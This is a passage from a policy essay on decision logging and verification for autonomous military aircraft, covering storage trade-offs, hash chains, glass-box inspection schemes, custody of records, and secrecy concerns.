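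Event-triggered capture is a common way to save storage. The aircraft keeps only the last 30 seconds of sensor data, continuously overwriting anything older. When a listed trigger occurs, such as a new target label, a weapon release or a boundary crossing, the aircraft permanently records those 30 seconds and the next 30. Each event takes 375 MB, so 40 events take 15 GB, a sixth of the full recording.

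But a trigger can fire only on what the aircraft's software detects. When the jet left the training range, its old map had the boundary in the wrong place, so a boundary trigger would not have fired. A person the detector misses doesn't set off a trigger either, although that miss may be the most important fact in the case. And if an error began two minutes before the event, the loop has already erased the start of the error.

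Random samples would help with missed detections. Saving ten seconds every five minutes produces 48 clips, or 3 GB. Any given moment has a one-in-thirty chance of being in a clip, so the samples will rarely include a particular accident, but reviewers can use them to estimate how often the detector misses things on ordinary flights. The aircraft could also keep continuous low-quality video at 2 Mbit/s, which takes 3.6 GB. A person could see what was there but couldn't use the video for an exact replay.

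For training flights at home, it is simpler to keep all the data for a while. A one-terabyte drive holds the data from eleven of these flights, and the ground crew can copy it after landing. People outside the aircraft, such as the rider thrown from the horse, need more than 30 seconds to ask for it, and this gives them time.

### Aircraft that don't come back

In combat, an aircraft and its recorder may both be lost. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, the drone had no antenna for contact with an operator and flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. Investigators believe that an operator programmed it to fly to the station, where its software was to pick the final target, such as a propane tank. Tom's Hardware's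 *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

The drone's computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object it was trained to attack. Those files show what its makers and operators had prepared it to do, but not what it detected in its last seconds or whether it had already selected a tank as a target. The account also comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage that the Times reporters saw was from two other drones.

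All of those files were on the drone before take-off. An armed force can copy the same kind of material, along with the mission limits and approvals, to separate storage on the ground before every flight. This adds no weight to the aircraft and requires no transmission in flight. The copy survives whatever happens to the aircraft, but data recorded during the flight is harder to preserve.

| Option | What it saves | Cost |
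|---|---|---|
| Send the decision log continuously by radio (80 kbit/s in the example) | Decisions up to the loss | Reveals the aircraft's position; jamming can block it |
| Send it in short bursts | Decisions up to the last burst | Brief exposure; loses everything since that burst |
| Copy it to a nearby aircraft by a narrow beam | Decisions, if the other aircraft survives | Extra equipment; the enemy may destroy both |
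| Carry crash-resistant memory | The full record, if somebody recovers it | Weight; the enemy may recover it first |

If the aircraft sent its new log entries every five minutes, each transmission would carry about 3 MB, and a shot-down aircraft would lose at most five minutes of decisions, though those are likely to matter most. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging design for software agents, has a similar weakness. If someone takes over the machine and deletes the end of the log, only copies held elsewhere can reveal the deletion.

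If the log shows an hour without orders, the commander may have planned the silence, the enemy may have jammed the link, or the radio may have broken. The aircraft should record which of these it detected or expected, when it last had confirmed contact, and what it had permission to do alone. Without this information, reviewers cannot tell whether somebody could have stopped the flight in time.

The aircraft can encrypt each log entry with a public key, while the private key stays at home, to keep an enemy who captures it from reading the log. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that an enemy could store encrypted data now and read it later with a quantum computer, so they recommend quantum-resistant encryption. The aircraft can also destroy a decryption key instead of wiping its whole memory, which is how *Agent Flight Recorder* handles deletion. If the armed force has a copy of that key, its investigators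 can still read a recorder they recover years later.

Encryption would also have kept the Ukrainian investigators out. A state can have good military reasons to encrypt its weapon's records, but it then becomes the only source for them. People harmed by the weapon therefore depend on someone being able to demand the records from that state.

### Several aircraft and several suppliers

An audit trail would have to record each track's origin and every change made to it as it passes between aircraft. Suppose one jet detects a vehicle and sends a second jet the label "target vehicle" with a confidence of 0.55. The second passes on the label without the confidence figure, and a third follows the vehicle. The third jet's log shows only a firm label from a friendly aircraft, so an investigator could not find the error from that log alone. The logs also need to show which aircraft proposed the task,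 which accepted it and which one, if any, was leading. Each track needs a number that is never reused. Analysts suspect that a reused track number helped mislead the crew of the USS Vincennes.

Investigators need accurate clocks to put events from several logs in order, but jamming may make satellite time unavailable. A clock with an error of 50 parts in a million drifts by 0.72 seconds in four hours. Two such clocks drifting in opposite directions would be 1.44 seconds apart, so an aircraft could seem to obey an order a second before the control station sent it. Numbering every message helps because investigators can match each message across the logs and know that it was sent before it was received. The aircraft and the station can also compare clocks at each contact and log the difference.

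Joint decisions take more storage too. If 20 aircraft each send ten 200-byte messages a second to all the others, and every receiver stores every message, the receivers' copies take about 11 GB in four hours. If receivers store only a 16-byte number for each message and leave the text with the sender, the whole group needs less than 1.5 GB. But if the enemy shoots down a sender, the text of its messages is lost. Storing full copies seems worthwhile because they take only about half a gigabyte per aircraft.

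Control can also pass between suppliers' programs on one aircraft. The Lieber Institute reports that in an April 2026 demonstration on Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ testbed, control moved between mission software from Applied Intuition, Accelint and Northrop Grumman. If one program had a no-fly zone in its data and the next never received it, each supplier could show that its own software had worked properly. The handover entry should therefore list the limits and tracks that the first program sent, those that the second accepted, and who ordered the switch.

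A buyer can join up the suppliers' logs in several ways. It can require a common format, which Ojewale and colleagues suggest building from a small set of shared fields, with extra fields for riskier uses. This makes the logs easy to compare, but rival companies first have to agree on the format. Alternatively, each company can keep its own log and share signed references to particular entries, with a few harmless details such as version numbers. This protects trade secrets, but an investigator still has to ask each company for the contents. The buyer can also fit its own recorder to the connection between programs. The recorder would capture every message independently of the suppliers, but it would miss the options that a planner rejected internally. For a military aircraft, the buyer's recorder plus a contractual duty to log rejected options looks like the best combination, because a supplier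 then can't hide an order it sent or received.

### One record, five readers

Few people need all of this information. *Accountability Capture* (2025), on record-keeping for AI, says information should be relevant to the relationship between the parties, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever is judging. Different readers can therefore see different parts of the same record. The table sketches how that might work for military aircraft and does not summarize existing rules.

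| Reader | What the view includes | What it leaves out | How the reader can stop deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | The unit's flights in pilots' terms; results for each software version | Suppliers' source code | Orders it at once |
| Independent investigator | The whole record, raw data, dictionary and replay software | Nothing technical | Orders it from every holder |
| Foreign buyer | Its own fleet's logs; notice of every software change | Other countries' flights | Uses a contract right that also binds the seller |
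| Legislature | Counts of flights, boundary crossings, overrides and waivers; serious incidents, in closed session if necessary | Most raw data | Sends a committee request |
| Public | The sequence of events, cause and correction after a serious incident; yearly counts | Tactics, sensor ranges, operators' names | Complains to the investigator |

The foreign buyer is the easiest to overlook. If the seller can update software remotely, the buyer's aircraft may behave differently from one week to the next. The buyer needs notice of each change, or its investigators could blame a pilot or a local setting. The legislature needs the number of flights as well as the number of incidents so that it can calculate an incident rate.

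Ojewale and colleagues ask organisations to record their retention policy but do not say how long to keep records, so any period for military aircraft is a judgement. A fleet of 150 aircraft, each making 100 of the four-hour flights a year, would produce about 2.2 TB of decision logs annually, and 1,350 TB of video if each aircraft had one camera. The armed force could easily keep the decision logs, approvals and software builds for the life of the fleet. It could keep full sensor recordings for 90 days and clips saved by a trigger for five years. Five years is longer than the two years a person injured by the US government normally has to file a claim, and longer than the roughly four years between the crash and the plaintiffs' request for the data in the Tesla case.

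A request to preserve data should be easy to make, because stopping deletion reveals nothing and a groundless request wastes only 90 GB of storage, while ignoring a valid one means losing the evidence. An injury, a lost aircraft or a report from civil radar should stop deletion automatically, and the order has to reach the suppliers and the control station as well as the squadron. In a war with thousands of flights, keeping full video of every one may be impossible, but the armed force could still keep all the decision logs and the video clips around weapon releases.

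### Would this slow things down?

Armed forces have reasons to resist recording requirements. A recorder adds weight and uses power, and engineers have to test any new flight software. A drone built to fly once has little room for crash-resistant memory. In a war, a month's delay in fielding a useful aircraft can also lead to deaths.

The basic log should be inexpensive, however, because much of it already exists. *FAIR^2 Drones* (2026), a data standard for wildlife research, says that flight logs from ArduPilot and PX4, two open-source autopilots, are easy to retrieve, and that most commercial drones can export theirs in a consistent format. These logs cover data such as position and battery level, not rejected options, but they show that drones used for wildlife research can carry a recorder. The computers in the Molniya drones cost only a few hundred dollars, according to Meduza. They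 can recognise propane tanks, so they can probably also write 144 MB to memory.

Recording a decision is also much quicker than requiring permission for it. Having the aircraft record which software build it loaded and who released it would delay an update by only a few seconds. Requiring three officers to approve every update would prevent pilots from getting the overnight corrections that Lt. Col. Jensen hopes for.

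The objection is stronger for the expensive items. Someone has to keep old builds and processors working for replay, persuade rival suppliers to use compatible formats, and pay people to answer outsiders' questions. Frequent updates make all of this harder. Cheap aircraft could reasonably be spared some of these requirements, but the duty should depend on the harm an aircraft can do, not its price, since the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was a mass-produced model. A one-way attack drone could carry a small log, with a full copy of its software, limits and approvals kept on the ground, while a reusable armed jet would need everything on the list.

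Al-Refai and colleagues warn that a common standard may come only after a serious incident. An armed force that adopts one earlier will sometimes have to fly an aircraft that can't record everything the standard requires, perhaps because a recorder has failed and the mission is urgent. The commander could then log a waiver, which under Ojewale and colleagues' scheme must have an owner, a reason and a limit on its time or scope.

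## How could outsiders check a record that must stay largely secret?

Even if a decision log recorded everything an outsider might ask about, an armed force could edit it before an investigator saw it, or refuse to show it to anyone because it contains real military secrets. A hash, a short code that changes if any bit of a file changes, helps with both problems because an outsider can hold it without being able to read the log.

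### Altering one record in three

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this simplified example uses three-digit ones. To calculate each record's hash, we multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the record, and keep the last three digits. The first record has no previous hash, so its calculation starts from an agreed number, 500. The records are based on the flight over the desert town.

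| Record | Original entry | Hash | Entry after the change | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator message, type 12 | 512 | Operator message, type 12 | 512 |
| 2 | Search-area limit set to 0 (off) | 584 | Search-area limit set to 1 (on) | 585 |
| 3 | Height 150 m | 238 | Height 150 m | 245 |

After the flight, an inspector receives the hashes 512, 584 and 238, but none of the records. A month later, someone in the armed force alters record 2 to make it look as if the limit had stayed on. When the inspector finally gets the file and recalculates the hashes, only the first matches, so record 1 is intact and the first change is in record 2. Record 3's hash is also different, although nobody altered that record, because its calculation includes the hash of record 2. A list of records linked this way is called a hash chain. An inspector who had kept only the last hash, 238, would know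 that something had changed but not where.

The toy version would be useless in practice, because anyone could work backwards from 584 to the hidden 0, and a forger could get 238 again by changing the height to 143 m. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit codes. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from such a code or to find two files that share one. Short records need extra protection, because an inspector could hash "limit 0" and "limit 1" and see which code matches. The armed force can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it and revealing the number only with the record.

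A chain gives little protection against its owner unless someone else holds a hash. The altered file above has a valid chain of its own (512, 585, 245). *Traceable World State* (2026), on a prototype log for robots, warns that an attacker who can replace the whole log and every outside copy of its hashes can build a new chain that passes every check. Cutting off the end is even easier, because if someone deletes record 3, the other two records still verify. *BioFirewall* (2026), on software that screens AI-designed DNA for dangerous sequences, explains that a shortened log looks the same as one that was always short. The inspector needs the final hash and the number of records to notice the cut.

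### The glass box

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, worked out how to use hashes to check attacks by armed drones. They were considering a treaty that would ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, but allow remotely controlled ones. The same drone could do either, depending on its software, and armed forces would be most unlikely to let foreign inspectors read that software. So they proposed looking for evidence of a human command after each attack:

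1. The operator's console stores the video and data that the operator saw, the commands the operator gave, and a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls. It also stores codes that identify the operator and the commander. These might come from physical keys, without which the weapon won't work.
2. The armed force keeps the part of this record that runs from just before the choice of target to the command to attack.
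3. A "glass box" at the console stores a hash of that part and the time of the command. The name refers to its design, which is open for anyone to examine. The hash and the time together form a "use of force identifier".
4. A second glass box, on the weapon, detects the missile launch or gunfire. It stores the time and a hash of the weapon's own data. Immediately after the attack, the console's box sends it the identifier over the data link.
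5. Inspectors from a treaty body visit periodically, check that the boxes work, and copy the identifiers. The body also has a register of all remotely operated weapons.
6. If someone questions an attack, the state produces its record, or selected parts of it, and the treaty body checks this against the hash.

The two boxes can be checked against each other. Suppose the weapon's box recorded a launch at 10:40:05. An identifier stamped 10:40:03 is consistent with a human command, but one stamped 10:40:07 would mean that the weapon fired first. The comparison works only if the two clocks agree closely. If no identifier reached the weapon, either the link was down or no registered console was in control.

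Gubrud (2014) argued in the post *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that it may be impractical to verify that a weapon has no autonomous mode, but possible to verify that a person controlled each attack. He also suggested a quota of random inspections, so that a state could not assume it would be inspected only after a scandal.

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, restated the scheme and added details. The treaty body would ask for the original records only once they no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps after some months and probably not much more than a year. It would choose which attacks to check at random or because of suspicious signs, such as a drone reacting faster than a person could. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack would first send its data to the control station for hashing. Before any treaty existed, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes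 and confirm on request that a recording was authentic.

Altmann argues that the cost would be negligible, because armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks and the hashing software is widely used. But the glass boxes and the defences against cheating still needed development and testing in 2024. Nobody seems to have published a trial on a weapon since then.

An aircraft that acts on an approval given hours earlier has no last-second command for a console to seal. A hash works on any file, so the boxes could seal the approval, the mission limits and the decision log. If 150 aircraft each make 100 flights a year, one 32-byte hash per flight would take up only 480 kB a year.

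### Prototypes in other fields

The nearest working system is a "passport" for nuclear warheads, described in Perry (2025), *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*. Every move or repair adds a sealed entry to a chain, along with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. A country can then prove that a warhead moved only between permitted sites, in a plausible time, without disclosing which sites. The system combines American and Russian hash functions so that neither side has to trust the other's. Perry's colleagues showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

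An air force might use a similar proof to show that every position in a jet's log lay inside the training range, without revealing the route. The proof would have to use the official boundary, not the one on the jet's old onboard map. It would also have to handle far more data, because the warhead system is designed for several updates a day and an aircraft might write ten records a second. It would apply only to the positions in the log, which could be wrong.

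*Agent Flight Recorder* tests its chain on records from software agents, and the chain detected every edit, deletion and reordering in those tests. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to each event. An aircraft that wrote 144,000 decision records in four hours would need about 74 MB more storage, half the size of the decision log. The paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The chain can protect an event that reaches the recorder, but doesn't guarantee that every event will.

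Another approach is to verify the weapon's software instead of its records. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes letting inspectors read only the code for critical functions, such as weapon release, and trace where its instructions come from. If the instructions come from a part of the system that the state keeps closed, the inspectors would assume that AI could be in control. A hash of the approved code would let them check later whether it had changed.

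The state could load different software after the inspectors left, though. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the software update problem. They discuss chips that would display a fingerprint of the AI model running on them, but describe the idea as speculative. They think states today have only a "very limited" ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons, and that five years of serious effort would raise it to "limited". They are much more optimistic about checking AI in data centres, partly because inspecting a weapon reveals so much about it.

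### What a matching hash proves

If a log matches the hash, it is the same file the hash was made from, and it existed by the time the outsider received the hash. Before then, a state that can secretly open a glass box could rewrite both the log and the hash. It has up to three months to do so if inspectors copy the hashes quarterly, but only minutes if the aircraft's hash goes to an outsider within minutes of landing.

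With quick delivery, an air force that wanted to falsify a log would have to do so before knowing which flights would matter. If it heard a week later about the rider thrown from a horse, it would be too late to insert an order from an operator, because the false log would have been needed on the day of the flight.

A matching hash does not prove that the log is true or complete, or that anyone thought carefully before approving an action. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that traditional arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Inspectors can count missiles, but a log entry is only a statement by the party under inspection.

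#### Missing records

A record can go missing by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that decides whether AI agents may take actions such as issuing a refund, and adds each decision to a hash chain. A deliberately weakened version, which confirmed records before they were safely on disk, lost seven decisions to database crashes in five runs, yet every chain still passed verification.

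The normal version of the system gives no answer until it has stored the record. Shaw tested the system in 70 runs by crashing, freezing or disconnecting its parts, and found no decision without a record among 155,946 requests. All the tests ran on one laptop, so they are weak evidence of how a flight computer would perform.

An aircraft could follow the same rule for weapons and refuse to release one unless it had stored the decision. The rule would be dangerous for collision avoidance, because a full memory card could stop the jet from turning away. Shaw's system has another setting that would suit this case, in which the action goes ahead and the software marks that it happened without a recorded decision.

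Shaw also counted 4,548 decisions that reached the client after its two-second deadline, and warned that a recorded permission doesn't mean the action took place. Gubrud and Altmann's second box would help because it detects the launch itself.

Deliberate omission is harder to prevent. In the design by Du and Chen, every message includes the hashes of the messages it is based on, so if someone deletes an order, the reply still contains that order's hash. An order given by voice would leave no such trace. Harack and colleagues suggest comparing different kinds of evidence, since a state might easily manipulate one source but struggle to manipulate many. For an aircraft, an inspector could compare the list of hashes with civil radar tracks or the number of missiles left in store.

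The inspector could check a random sample of flights rather than every one. Suppose 2% of flights have missing or false logs. If the inspector picks 150 flights at random from civil radar records, the chance that the sample includes at least one of these is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. This works only if the inspector chooses the flights, and does so from a list that the armed force didn't write.

#### False inputs

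The glass box would seal a false entry as securely as a true one. If someone fed the console a recording of an earlier target, the box would store a valid hash of the wrong video. An enemy could also send false satellite-navigation signals, and the log would contain wrong positions even though nobody on the aircraft's own side had cheated. Radar tracks, satellite images or wreckage could expose either problem, but only for flights where such evidence exists.

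Perry's system also depends on accurate data. The paper argues that the United States and Russia have good reasons to keep their own warhead databases correct, because a false entry could cause them to lose track of a weapon. A military would have a similar reason not to falsify a log that its engineers and pilots use every day, because false entries would mislead them.

#### Unregistered weapons

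A weapon that the state never registered has no glass box and leaves no hashes. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for evidence on the battlefield instead. If a captured drone has no means of receiving remote commands, that is strong evidence that it operated by itself. Drones that react faster than people can, or fly in groups too large for people to direct, would also be suspicious.

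Kallenborn acknowledges that military drones may be encrypted or destroy themselves, and that drones on pre-programmed routes can appear to coordinate. This evidence might expose a secret autonomous weapon, but it would rarely explain a particular decision.

#### Operators who approve everything

Gubrud and Altmann wanted commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire if they lacked it. They also suggested requiring one deliberate action to select a target and another to attack it. A record can show that an operator took both actions, but the operator may have done so out of habit.

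Suppose an operator approves all 400 of the software's suggestions, taking about two seconds for each. Every record would pass the inspector's check, and only the response times and lack of refusals would reveal a problem. But a quick approval isn't always careless, because the operator may have been watching the target for an hour. The armed force could test whether operators catch errors by planting wrong suggestions in exercises. If 20 of 400 suggestions were wrong and the operator approved all 20, the approvals would provide very little protection.

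### Who should hold the hash, and who should open the file?

Different people can do these two jobs. A hash reveals so little that many parties can hold a copy. In Du and Chen's design, the vendor, the operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same hash, so none of them can change the record unnoticed. An air force could send each flight's hashes to the inspector general, a court and an ally on the same day.

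The parties could put the hashes on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. *Agent Flight Recorder* estimates that this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events and considers it worthwhile only when the parties have not agreed in advance on an intermediary they trust. The blockchain preserves only the hashes, so if the armed force deletes a log, outsiders can prove that it existed but can't read it.

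Anyone who checks the record by reading it learns its secrets. The ratings below are judgements based on how similar bodies work, since none of the bodies rated is known to have checked such a record for an autonomous aircraft.

| Who opens the file | Independence | Secrecy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service itself | Low: it may be judging its own orders | Strongest | Same day |
| Inspector general | Moderate: outside the unit, but under the same department | Strong | Months or years |
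| Cleared outside experts | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Strong if the group is small | Days, if they already have clearance |
| Court-appointed examiner | High | Good in closed session | Often years, because someone has to sue first |
| Allied exchange | Moderate: separate command, shared interests | Good between close allies | Weeks or months |
| International body | High | Weakest: staff from many countries | Months, or about a year under Altmann's scheme |

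The service has to read the log first because it may need to ground the fleet that night. If someone outside the service already held the log's hash, letting the service read it first would do less harm to the evidence. An inspector general could then check the service's account, unless the secretary stopped the inquiry.

In a dispute like the B-29 case, a court-appointed examiner with clearance could read the withheld report and tell the judge whether it contained real secrets. The government might still object to giving the examiner access.

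Allies who fly the same aircraft have good reason to look for its faults, but they also depend on the seller for parts and updates, so they may prefer to raise a fault privately. A private report would probably help other air forces more than it would help an injured person.

Foreigners would find an international body the most credible checker, but it would also be the least likely to get access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can inspect nuclear facilities and report violations to the UN Security Council. Its board has 35 member states, 13 of them chosen for their nuclear capability, so even this agency answers partly to the countries it inspects.

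The recent history of arms control is discouraging too. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight at all. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. The Geneva talks have not created a body that could collect hashes from autonomous weapons.

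For now, a panel of outside experts looks like the best choice. The experts would need security clearance before any accident, and a legislature or a court should choose them, not the air force. Any country could set up such a panel without waiting for a treaty. The pool of candidates would be small because many people who understand these systems have worked for the companies that make them. An expert who depends on a clearance for a living may also hesitate to embarrass the department that grants it.

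### What an enemy could learn from the logs

Armed forces have good reasons to keep these logs secret. The log of the left turn puts the first radar detection at 9.8 km. One such figure reveals little, but an enemy with hundreds of them could estimate how close an aircraft can get before the radar detects it. The planner's scores would show which routes the aircraft is likely to take and where to wait for it. Changes in the tracker's labels would show which disguises work, and entries about lost links would show which jamming succeeded.

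Such a weakness could last a long time, because fixing a learned component may require new training data and months of tests, while an armed force can change a radio code overnight. If every aircraft in the fleet runs the same software, one leaked log could endanger all of them. Inspectors and their computers would also be obvious targets for spies.

Even the hashes could reveal how many attacks took place. Each identifier includes a time, so 40 of them from one night would mean 40 attacks, although Gubrud and Altmann write that a stolen database of identifiers would contain only "strings of gibberish". To keep the number secret, outsiders could take a single hash each day that covers all flights, even on days with none.

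Harack and colleagues describe a general transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state may become less secure by being open enough to prove that it is following the rules. They consider this tradeoff especially severe for weapons.

#### Sealed deposit

The first answer is to keep the log sealed until outsiders have a reason to read it. The armed force can deposit an encrypted copy with another institution and divide the key so that nobody can open the file alone. The deposited copy also protects against deletion, which a hash can't do. According to Perry, Richard Garwin proposed sealing declarations of NATO and Soviet forces as early as 1990, and the US National Academies discussed sealed declarations of nuclear stockpiles in 2005.

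#### Selective disclosure

An investigator can check 40 seconds of a four-hour flight without seeing the rest if the aircraft builds a Merkle tree from its records. The aircraft hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. To prove that one record belongs to the sealed log, the armed force reveals that record and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For a flight with 144,000 records, the proof takes 18 hashes, or 576 bytes, and the other 143,999 records stay hidden. If the aircraft also hashes each field separately, the armed force can reveal a record's time and chosen route without revealing its radar range.

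This would protect secrets, but it could also allow a misleading account. Cruise, for example, showed journalists a genuine video that ended at its car's first stop, leaving out what happened next. The investigator should therefore choose which records to open and be able to ask for more.

#### Delayed release

Altmann's delay of up to about a year would protect plans and positions, which soon go out of date. Harack and colleagues also discuss an agreed gap between the use of an AI system and its inspection, because a state might otherwise refuse any inspection. But a year's delay would do little to protect longer-lasting secrets, such as the range of a radar that stays in service for 20 years. It could also use up half of the two years that a person injured by the US government normally has to file a claim.

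#### Published statistics

Publishing yearly counts of flights, boundary crossings and overrides would keep most tactical detail secret. The totals would be more believable if experts with security clearances compared a random sample with the sealed logs. An injured person still couldn't use the totals to find out what happened on a particular flight.

#### Where secrecy still wins

These replies answer much of the objection for training flights at home, where a cleared examiner can read the log and the public can get a sequence of events. They work less well when the cause of an accident is itself secret. If a jet failed to detect a light aircraft because its radar misses small targets below a certain height, publishing that cause would show an enemy how to approach. The air force could tell the examiner at once and publish the cause after fixing the radar, but the fix might take years,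 and the injured pilot would have to trust the examiner until then.

In war, a state may reasonably refuse to reveal even that a flight took place. It can also stop cooperating at any time, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges for verification devices built into military systems. If outsiders already hold a record's hash, the state can't plausibly claim that no record existed, but they still need a court, a legislature or another government to make the state disclose it.
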